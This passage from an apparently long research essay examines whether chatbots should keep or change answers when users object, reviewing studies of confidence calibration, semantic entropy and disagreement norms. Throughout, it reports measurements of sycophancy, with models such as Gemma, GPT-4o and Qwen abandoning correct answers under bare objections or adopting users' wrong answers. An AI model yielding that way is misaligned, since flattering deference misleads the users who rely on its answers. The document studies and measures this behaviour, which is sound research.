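Common misconceptions also undermine the assumption about users. Someone who shares a misconception will accept the model's wrong answer and dispute a right one, much as most of Koriat's students preferred the wrong answer to deceptive questions. The few users who object to a popular error are likely to be well informed, but the model will be at its most confident when they object.

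### Whether consistency can justify confidence

A defender of Lackey's norm could reasonably reply that a model can be fully justified in its confidence in a misconception, if justification requires only that an agent make the best use of the information it has. Yax and colleagues argue that a model has no direct access to the truth, only to its own beliefs, so its consistency may be the best estimate of correctness available to it. They add that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors by itself.

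That defence makes the norm easier to satisfy but much less useful. It would permit a model to hold firm on an error it repeats 16 times out of 16. It also doesn't account for the new evidence a model gains when a user objects, since the user may have learned about the subject elsewhere.

Repetition is also weak support for an answer. Sixteen samples from one model share the same training data and weights, so a mistake in either can affect them all. They are closer to one person repeating a claim 16 times than to 16 people who worked it out separately. If a model should give little weight to a user's repeated objection, it should also give little weight to its own repeated answer.

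The evidence on human overconfidence suggested that justification should depend on how often a method leads to the truth. If so, consistency can still justify a model's confidence in fields where someone has checked that consistent answers are usually right. In other fields, the model may be just as confident, but the norm doesn't yet permit it to hold firm.

Researchers have tried to train models to judge their knowledge without relying on familiarity. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained it on ordinary trivia to judge whether it knew an answer. They used d′ to measure how well the model's "yes" and "no" separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong. A d′ of zero means no separation, and about 1 means moderate separation. On the invented events, d′ rose from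 0.20 to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the terms can't explain the gain, because no real-world knowledge could help. But they had taught the model only half of the invented facts, and that teaching may have made the questions about those facts familiar to the model.

They also tested three commercial models from late 2025 on trivia, asking each question and, separately, whether the model knew the answer. The last column again assumes that users are ten times as likely to object to wrong answers:

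| Model | All answers correct | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 88% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 96% | 69% |

These models were right about most of what they claimed to know, but mainly because they were right about most of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know the answer 96% of the time, and that claim raised its chance of being right by less than one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed to know less often, but when it said it didn't know, 82% of its answers were still correct. A model that held firm only when it claimed to know would therefore give up many correct answers and still be wrong in a large share of the disputes where it did hold firm.

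## How models weigh advice against their own earlier answer

The experiments on fluency and consistency measured a model's confidence before anyone had disagreed with its answer. When someone does disagree, the model's earlier answer is usually still in the transcript, which a chatbot processes again before each reply. That answer adds no new information about the question, yet several models are more confident when the transcript includes it. Contrary advice also lowers their confidence more than it should.

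### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both effects, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked Gemma which of two latitudes was right for a city, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second turn, the prompt reported an answer supposedly from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, and they made it agree, disagree or give no answer, trying every combination on 2,000 questions.

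The transcript showed Gemma's first answer in half of the trials and "xx" in its place in the other half. Hiding the answer would be impossible with people, who remember what they said, but a language model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the transcript. Gemma had the same question, advice and knowledge in both versions, so any difference between them must come from seeing its own choice.

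Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85% and 39%.

Keeping an earlier answer can be reasonable. In the trials without advice, Gemma had no reason to change its answer, yet it did so about 12% of the time when the answer was hidden, because of randomness and small differences in the prompt. Showing the answer removed this noise, which is an improvement, but it also made Gemma overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues computed confidence from rescaled token probabilities. Without advice, Gemma's final confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and 21 percentage points too high when it was visible.

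They also tested three explanations. The first was that Gemma was just copying its earlier answer, in which case it would copy a wrong one too. So they asked which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected the planted answer about 75% of the time. The second was that Gemma gives more weight to text in the prompt than to its own memory. But the bias persisted when they invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt.

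The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. With that attribution, Gemma changed the answer in 33% of trials when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The control is imperfect because the prompt also listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to ignore that answer. It is still good evidence against simple anchoring on whatever answer came first.

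### How far advice should move a model

Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of saying A, and if A is right, a 70% chance. Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | adviser says A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should therefore become 17 percentage points less confident in B but still prefer it. If the adviser had said B, the model's confidence in B should have risen to 90%.

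This assumes that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently. According to the prompt, the adviser had learned from the same dataset, so they would probably share some mistakes, and the model should then lose even less confidence. If both were right on 60% of questions, instead of the 56% that independence implies, confidence in B should fall only to 67%.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, the model's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule if the adviser disagreed, but only 1.10 times as far if the adviser agreed. In the example, a ratio of 2.58 would lower the model's confidence in B from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch to A.

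Under Bayes' rule, a model facing two options should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's actual switching points, again with the answer hidden, were much higher:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch when confidence is below | Mostly switched when confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually deferred to such an adviser unless it was at least 77% confident in its own answer. Above that level, switching dropped steeply. So Gemma did hold firm when its confidence was high, as Lackey's norm recommends, but it needed far too much confidence to do so.

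Kumaran and colleagues found the same two biases in two other models whose confidence they could measure. The table shows how far final confidence was above or below the ideal, in percentage points:

| Model | No advice, answer visible | Disagreement, answer hidden | Disagreement, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | +14 | −31 | −25 |

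The last column is closest to an ordinary conversation. Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly rational there only because two large errors cancel out on average. In GPT-4o, the overreaction to disagreement outweighs the other error, and the model changed its answer 84% of the time even when its earlier answer was visible.

o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, behaved similarly to Gemma, although OpenAI didn't provide its token probabilities. After the adviser disagreed, it changed 82% of hidden answers and 36% of visible ones. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, so the researchers did not analyse it further. All of these models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the size of the bias may depend on the model and the prompt. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that the tendency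 to favour one's own choices varies greatly with how the prompt is built and may be weaker in larger models.

### Whose answer it appears to be

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a model trusts an answer more because the model gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented each of the four options in a multiple-choice question either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident the model was that the option was right. Six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were more confident in options presented as their own replies, on average by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal labels such as "high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

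Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% for options presented as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% for those in the user's message. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though some remains.

The experiment tests the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own, because the model would not have chosen most of the options that appeared as its reply. The wording of the percentage prompt also differed, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their finding with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which should have favoured the user's answers. But the user's message listed an answer without endorsing it, so there was little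 opinion to agree with.

By contrast, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, put a model's own answer back into its reply, asked for a new confidence rating and found almost no change. Across five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, stated confidence moved by at most 2 points for any model on any set.

These results are compatible. In Kim and Kang's test, the answer appeared in the same place both times, after the word "Guess:" in the model's reply. The model's only record of writing an answer is the transcript, which was essentially the same in both cases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed whose answer it appeared to be, and Kumaran and colleagues changed whether the model could see it. Confidence seems to rise when the model sees an answer that the transcript presents as its own, whoever produced it.

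Kim and Kang also found a smaller preference for a model's own answers when the prompt didn't say where the answers came from. On questions that a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4 points higher than another model's. This may just reflect the belief that led to the mistake. The form of an answer mattered more. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 11 points more confidence than another correct form. Across all the questions, the standard form got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer.

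Newer models don't always become more confident as they build on their own answers. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate. By the fifth turn, Claude's confidence had fallen by 3 points, and the other two models' confidence had changed by less than one. This condition used only 15 questions per model, too few to rule out a confidence boost like Gemma's.

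### Separating sycophancy from a reasonable update

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves toward it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from updating on evidence by comparing how models responded to the same opinion from the user and from a third party. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people would consider an action moral. One version of the prompt included no opinion, one attributed the opinion to a named third party, and one attributed it to the user with the words "I believe". Nothing in the prompt suggested that the user was better informed than the third party, so any extra movement toward the user's opinion counts as sycophancy.

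Movement is measured in log odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. For Llama 3.2 3B, movement was 0.62 greater when the advice came from the user instead of a third party, enough to move a probability from 50% to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was only about 0.07, which would move a probability of 50% by less than 2 points. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 in total when the user gave the advice. A simple before-and-after test would have counted all of that as sycophancy, but about four-fifths of it also occurred when the advice came from a third party.

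That doesn't show that the response was the right size, so Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. This tests whether a model's probabilities are coherent, so it works even for moral questions with no agreed answer.

Suppose a model's own estimates imply that an outcome is 67% likely, and a user's opinion raises the model's answer by 10 points. If the model first answered 75%, its error grows from 8 points to 18. If it first answered 55%, its error shrinks from 12 points to 2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion increased the typical error by 0.03 where the model had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it by 0.09 where the model had underreacted. The change over all cases was only 0.004, so the average hid both effects, much as it did for Gemma 3 27B.

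The benchmark leaves out the user's opinion entirely, however, so it counts even a justified response to a well-informed user as an error.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give coherent estimates in all three versions of the prompt. With one training method, the model became less sycophantic partly by deferring more to third parties. The extra movement toward users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while movement toward third parties rose from about zero to 0.66.

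### Resistance to correct feedback

Models that overreact to disagreement often still fail to accept good corrections. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

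The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. It labeled 63% to 100% of them as failures by Claude to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended thinking. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the labels.

On a hard maths problem, a model may accept a correction but lack the skill to use it. Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of resistance to correction, because a model that is told it is wrong can simply pick another option. The models often returned to the same one or two options anyway.

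High confidence didn't explain the models' resistance to feedback. When two Llama 4 models multiplied five-digit numbers, the average token probability of their first answers didn't predict the models' accuracy after feedback. A model that followed Lackey's norm would have resisted most where its confidence was highest.

The content of the feedback did matter. On problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% accuracy with detailed feedback, 27 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This partly meets the requirement that an agent should respond more to new evidence than to a bare denial, although detailed feedback also makes a problem easier to solve.

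### Why neither bias amounts to a norm

A model can look principled when its confidence is boosted by seeing its own answer, or open-minded when it is overreacting to disagreement. Gemma held firm much more often when its earlier answer was visible than when it was hidden. A defender of the steadfast norm might justify the boost by citing the model's personal information about its own state, but that can't explain the difference, because Gemma had any such information in both versions. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, presenting an option as the model's own raised its confidence in both right and wrong options.

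Overreacting to disagreement also violates a conciliatory norm. Under Elga's version, a model should multiply the odds that its answer is right by 7/3 when an adviser who is right 70% of the time agrees, and divide them by 7/3 when that adviser disagrees. Gemma adjusted by about the right amount after agreement but far too much after disagreement, and it often deferred to an adviser who was only guessing.

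A user can't tell from one exchange whether a model is following the evidence or one of these biases. A developer could test this by giving the model the same objection with its earlier answer visible, hidden or attributed to someone else, and by varying the objector's stated accuracy. If the model were following the evidence, its response would depend heavily on the objector's accuracy and very little on who was said to have given the answer. This test would only cover disagreement without supporting arguments, and calibration may change in other ways when a user argues the point.

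## Calibration after a user has objected

A steadfast norm applies only when someone disagrees, so a model's calibration over all its answers is the wrong measure for it. Users may object mostly to wrong answers, which makes the model less accurate in disputes than elsewhere. This selection effect occurs even if the model's confidence never changes. An objection can also distort the confidence signal, even when users object at random.

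### Selective objections

In the earlier example, a model was right on 90% of its answers but only 47% of the disputed ones, because users objected to 5% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. If users instead object to 10% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 answers they dispute 90 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so the model is right in 82% of disputes. A constant confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated overall in both cases, but the model has good reason to hold firm only in the second.

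For the general rule, let a be the chance that an answer is right before anyone objects, r the share of right answers that users dispute, and w the share of wrong answers that they dispute. Disputed right answers then make up a × r of all answers, and disputed wrong ones (1 − a) × w. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a disputed answer is right:

odds after an objection = a / (1 − a) × r / w

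How much an objection lowers the odds that an answer is right depends only on w / r, where w is the share of wrong answers that users dispute and r is the share of right answers they dispute. Users who dispute 10% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones change the odds as much as users who dispute 50% and 5%. An objection makes an answer more likely wrong than right only if w / r is larger than the odds that the answer was right before the objection. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, users would have to be more than 9 times as likely to dispute it if it were wrong. At 96%, roughly the accuracy that Alnasser and colleagues found for first answers to factual questions, they would have to be more than 24 times as likely.

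An objection can even be evidence that an answer is right. If many users share a misconception, they might dispute 20% of right answers on the subject and 5% of wrong ones. An objection to an answer with a 90% chance of being right would then raise its odds from 9:1 to 36:1, or a chance of about 97%.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) uses a stricter standard than overall calibration, requiring confidence to match accuracy within many groups of answers. A model can be perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about citations in functional analysis and underconfident about the capitals of US states, because the two errors cancel. The paper defines its groups by the question and the answer, so a developer would have to add the user's reaction to make disputed answers a separate group.

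### How often objecting users are right

The best data on real users come from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026). Huang used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and selected 1,777 from 2023 to 2025 in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Language models labelled whether the assistant was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back. When the assistant endorsed the user's position, users who replied pushed back 7.2% of the time if the assistant was correct and 12.2% if it was not. When the assistant challenged their position, they pushed back 19.3% of the time if it was correct and 23.8% if it was not.

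Two experiments measured how often people overrode an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was designed to be right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer and could consult GPT-4o, which was set to give right and wrong answers at random. Those who consulted it overrode 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones.

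The last column applies each pair of rates to an answer with a 90% chance of being right:

| Source of the rates | Right answers disputed | Wrong answers disputed | Odds divided by | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented example | 5% | 50% | 10 | 47% |
| Second invented example | 10% | 20% | 2 | 82% |
| Huang, after endorsements | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 | 84% |
| Huang, after challenges | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 | 88% |
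| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 28% | 39% | 1.4 | 87% |
| Shaw and Nave | 7.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 | 76% |

All the measured ratios are far below ten. If they are typical, an objection from an ordinary user is only weak evidence of a mistake, and a model whose 90% confidence is accurate should usually keep its answer. The measured ratios would then favour the steadfast norm more than the tenfold ratio does.

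None of the studies measured exactly the right thing, however. In the experiments, people overrode advice silently, and people who bother to write an objection may be better informed, or just more stubborn. Huang's conversations were about positions users already held, not questions they asked because they didn't know the answer. The labels are also uncertain. When a different model relabelled some of the challenges, users had pushed back on 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones, which would reduce 90% confidence to 82%. The model that labelled users' replies missed more than half of the disagreements in a separate test, although this wouldn't affect the ratio of the two pushback rates if it missed them equally often after correct and incorrect challenges.

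The ratio also depends on the situation. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a small payment and immediate feedback raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20% to 42%. If people had still rejected 7.3% of right answers, an objection would have reduced a confidence of 90% to 61%. *ChatBench* (2025) found that users corrected Llama 3.1 8B much more often than GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't safely apply one product's ratio to another.

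### How an objection distorts confidence

Researchers can measure distortion separately from selection by objecting to every answer, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this with three small models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered a factual question in one to four words. The researchers replied with a message chosen at random from eight kinds, based on research on persuasion. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), some were rude, some appealed to what most people think, and one kind suggested a different answer. The researchers kept sending messages until the model changed its answer or the conversation reached five turns.

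One study measured calibration with expected calibration error at turn T (ECE@T), which is the usual ECE computed only from the answers at that turn. If the model has changed its answer, ECE@T scores the new one. It therefore measures how well the model's confidence matches the accuracy of its current answers, not whether the model should have kept its original ones.

On TriviaQA, Llama's calibration error, measured by token probability, rose from 6.4% at the first turn to 26.4% at the second. Measured by stated confidence, it rose from 22.0% to 41.7%. The token-probability error also rose on two other question sets, by 14 and 10 percentage points, because Llama became more overconfident. Across the three sets, Llama switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence increased. A developer who took rising confidence as a sign that the model had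 learned something from the user would often be wrong.

The change in calibration error depended on the model and on how confidence was measured. Averaged over several confidence measures, the error rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen but only 3 for Gemma. In a few cases it fell slightly. Newer models may be less affected, since *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) found that, among 60 models, the more recent ones give in to user pressure less often.

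Zhang and colleagues also computed the token probabilities of later-turn answers from the original question alone, leaving out the conversation. This lowered the second-turn error from 26.4% to 8.1% for Llama, from 33.4% to 24.7% for Qwen, and from 15.5% to 10.3% for Gemma. The lower figures are only about a point above the same models' first-turn errors without the conversation, so nearly all of the increase came from including the conversation in the input. One likely reason is that an answer suggested by the user becomes easy to predict once it is in the transcript, whether or not it is true.

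Scoring an answer outside the conversation is therefore a simple way to avoid much of the distortion. But it also leaves out anything useful the user has said, such as a correct explanation of the mistake.

Calibration can also fail when users are being helpful. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested conversations in which one participant gives increasingly informative hints and the model guesses. Confidence should rise as the hints accumulate, but the scores produced by common measurement methods often didn't rise and were poorly calibrated.

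### A calibrator trained on disputes

Zhang and colleagues trained their probe, MTCal, to estimate confidence at every turn. Standard training methods can't minimise ECE directly because the score jumps when an answer moves from one bin to another. So for each turn, they sorted the answers into bins by token probability and calculated the share of correct answers in each bin. They then trained the probe to predict that share from the model's hidden state. If 60% of the answers in a bin at turn two were correct, the target for every answer in that bin was 0.6.

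On TriviaQA, the calibrator's error after the first objection was 2.3% for Llama, 3.1% for Qwen and 9.2% for Gemma. When trained only on TriviaQA, it worked nearly as well for Llama on two other question sets. The researchers then used its estimates to influence the model's choice of words, which kept Llama's accuracy relatively stable across turns.

They also trained a version on all turns pooled together. For Llama on TriviaQA, its error was 8.4% over all turns but 21.3% at the second turn, which shows how an overall average can hide errors in disputes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated overall. A model calibrated overall may still be miscalibrated at individual turns, because errors at different turns can cancel.

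Like any probe, the calibrator needs hidden states and answers already marked as right or wrong, which GPT-3.5 Turbo marked in this case. A more serious limitation is that the simulated users objected to every answer, so the calibrator could learn how objections distort a signal but not how real objections relate to correctness.

In one example conversation, a user asks for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. The model correctly answers Henry IV, and the calibrator gives 65% confidence. The user objects twice, the second time rudely, and the model keeps its answer. The calibrator's confidence rises to 69% and then 75%. This may be reasonable in training, where the objections are random and an answer that survives them is more likely to be right. With real users, though, each independent objection would normally be some evidence against the answer.

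The odds formula can roughly correct the calibrator's estimate after a user objects. Suppose the calibrator gives 80% to an answer that the model has kept, and real users are twice as likely to object to wrong answers as to right ones. The objection lowers the odds from 4 to 2, so the answer has a 67% chance of being right. This assumes that users object to right answers at the same rate whatever the calibrator's estimate, and likewise for wrong answers.

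Using a language model to play the user wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Huang had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message in the WildChat conversations. After endorsements, the model objected 16% of the time when the assistant was correct and 58% when it was not, a ratio of 3.6 compared with 1.7 for real users. A calibrator trained on these dialogues would treat objections as stronger evidence of error than real users' objections are. After an objection, it would tend to lower its confidence in an answer from 90% to 72%, whereas the rates for real users imply 84%.

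Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a calibrator that includes the user's behaviour explicitly. Ordinary Platt scaling turns a model's confidence score Z into a probability by fitting a straight line to the log odds. Their version lets the line change with what the user did:

log odds of being right = β + αZ + γ₁ + γ₂Z

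The terms β and α describe the model's accuracy when the user does nothing, while γ₁ and γ₂ apply when the user has, for example, confidently suggested an answer. For an objection, selection alone at constant rates would only shift the line, so γ₁ would equal log(r / w) and γ₂ would be zero. If the objection also made confidence less informative, γ₂ would be negative and the line would be flatter.

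The experiments had the user suggest an answer before the model gave one, so they did not test objections. When the simulated users were right about as often as they claimed to be, the new method, using token probability, explained 5% of the variation in whether a model's forecasts were correct. Ordinary Platt scaling did slightly worse than always predicting the average accuracy. When the users' stated confidence was uninformative, even the new method explained almost nothing.

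### Four signals in the same dialogues

How an objection affects calibration depends on the confidence signal. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared four signals in the same dialogues: stated confidence, token probability, P(True), and a probe trained on first answers and then left unchanged. The dialogues used Qwen 2.5 7B and 200 trivia questions.

When Tran only asked the model to answer again, its accuracy barely changed. But its stated confidence fell by 10 points, its token probability rose by 14, the probe's estimate rose by 15 and P(True) rose by less than one. The next table shows what happened when Tran challenged every answer and suggested a wrong one:

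| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Stated confidence seems to become better calibrated after the challenge, but mostly because accuracy fell. The model was underconfident by about 30 points both before and after. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite change for the same model on questions from the same trivia set: the error of its stated confidence rose from 44% to 58%. They used different prompts and objections, which is another reason not to rely on a single calibration figure.

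P(True) remained the most reliable measure after the user objected. In the 30 cases where the model gave up a right answer, P(True) fell by an average of 85 points from the right answer to the one that replaced it, so the model was adopting answers it would have marked as false. A system that checked P(True) before changing an answer could have prevented many of these errors. But this result comes from one small model, and a model can give a high P(True) to a misconception.

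The probe became less useful because its estimate rose even when the model kept a wrong answer. On new questions, the estimate rose by an average of 32 points for wrong answers that the model kept when simply asked to answer again. The finding held less strongly for Llama 3 8B and did not hold for four other models. At least for Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained only on first answers can rate an answer as more likely to be correct later in the conversation just because the model kept it.

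Tran also separated the act of disagreeing from any answer the user supplied. The model had first answered 119 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly:

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States the right answer and objects | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
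| States a wrong answer and objects | 0 | 30 |

The answer a user supplied did much more to correct mistakes than disagreement alone. When the user supplied the right answer and also objected, only eight more mistakes were corrected than when the user just supplied the answer. Most of the right answers that appeared to be lost when the user did both were scoring errors. With other models and questions, supplying the right answer also corrected at least four times as many mistakes as asking again or agreeing.

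When the user disagreed without offering another answer, the model still abandoned 71 right answers, almost as many as when the user stated a wrong one, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. Like Gemma's overreaction to contrary advice, this is a reason to train models to resist unsupported denials. An objection that includes an alternative gives the model something to evaluate, but the model also adopted many wrong alternatives.

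A supplied answer seems to have much of its effect by being in the prompt, so a model that adopts it need not be trying to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also follow false claims from other sources. A user's false claim moved their answers by a similar amount whether they were told that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would.

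### The accuracy a steadfast norm needs

To apply a steadfast norm, a developer needs to know how often the original answer is right, given the model's confidence before the objection and the fact that a user objected:

A(c) = P(original answer is right | earlier confidence = c, user objects)

A model's confidence before the objection is the safer starting point for deciding whether to keep its answer, because the objection hasn't yet distorted it. A later signal, such as P(True), the probability the model gives that its answer is true, can be added if it improves predictions on real disputes. A low expected calibration error (ECE) at a later turn T doesn't show that the model kept its right answers, because it could abandon many of them and still be perfectly calibrated about the new ones.

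A(c) also gives the confidence a model should need before it holds firm, which depends partly on its users. Suppose a developer wants the model to keep a disputed answer only if the answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. If the model's confidence before the objection is calibrated and users are twice as likely to object to wrong answers as to right ones, that confidence must be at least 89%. If users are ten times as likely to object to wrong answers, it must be nearly 98%.

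A conciliatory norm requires the same number, because Elga's rule is based on the probability of being right in such a disagreement. In the version that *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes, that probability also depends on "whatever you have learned about the circumstances" in which you and the other person judged the claim. For a chatbot, those circumstances include whether the user gave a reason, named another answer or only said that the model was wrong, so A(c) could be different for each kind of objection.

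Estimating A(c) directly requires a sample of real disputes, and only the disputed answers have to be checked. If users object to 11% of answers, as in the second invented example, about 9,000 conversations would yield 1,000 disputes, enough to estimate an overall accuracy of 82% to within about 2.4 points. Separate estimates for each level of confidence and kind of objection would need many more disputes.

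## Repeated sampling as a measure of when to yield

The accuracy needed to justify holding firm depends on how confident the model was before the user objected. Repeated sampling estimates that confidence by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary.

### From repeated answers to entropy

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which measures variation in the meaning of the answers and ignores differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

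1. Ask the model the question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose a model answers 16 times. Twelve of the answers agree, and the other four all give one different answer.

H = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

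If all 16 answers agreed, the entropy would be zero. If the four dissenting answers also differed from one another, it would be 1.31 bits, so entropy depends on how much the dissenting answers vary as well as how many there are.

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question from 2023 models such as Llama 2. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. They designed semantic entropy to catch errors that change from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. They warned that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it has learned a common misconception.

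### Entropy and yielding in the MUSE experiment

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of variation predicts when a model will yield, using a method they call MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). They asked seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business and computed the entropy of each model's choices. The six open models answered each question 100 times. Because of the cost, GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set of questions 50 times each.

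In the second stage, the model chose from four options, one of which was right. The researchers then suggested a fifth option, always a wrong one, and told the model to re-evaluate the question and choose between its original answer and the new option. The table shows how often models switched:

| Model | Economics, zero entropy | Economics, above zero | Diagnosis, zero entropy | Diagnosis, above zero |
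|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4% | 21.4% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Average of all seven | 10.1% | 37.6% | 29.0% | 39.6% |

Models generally yielded more often when their earlier answers had varied, but the size of the effect depended on the subject. GPT-5.4 was four times as likely to yield on economics questions when the entropy of its earlier answers was above zero, but hardly more likely on medical diagnosis.

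Llama's 77.2% comes from a small number of questions. Its overall switching rate on economics was 9.9%, which implies that its answers varied on about 35 of the 844 questions (4%). About two-thirds of its switches therefore happened on questions where all 100 samples had agreed. The same calculation gives about 70% for GPT-5.4. Making these models stand by every unanimous answer would prevent most of their switching on economics, but whether that would help depends on how often those answers were right.

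### Whether yielding under uncertainty is sycophancy

Guo and colleagues call switching answers at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and switching above zero "uncertainty-driven conformity". They compare the difference to a distinction in social psychology between going along with people to avoid conflict and going along because they may know better. On this reading, tests that count every switch as sycophancy overstate the problem. Mistral 3.2 24B switched on 19.8% of all the economics questions but on 13.5% of those where its entropy was zero.

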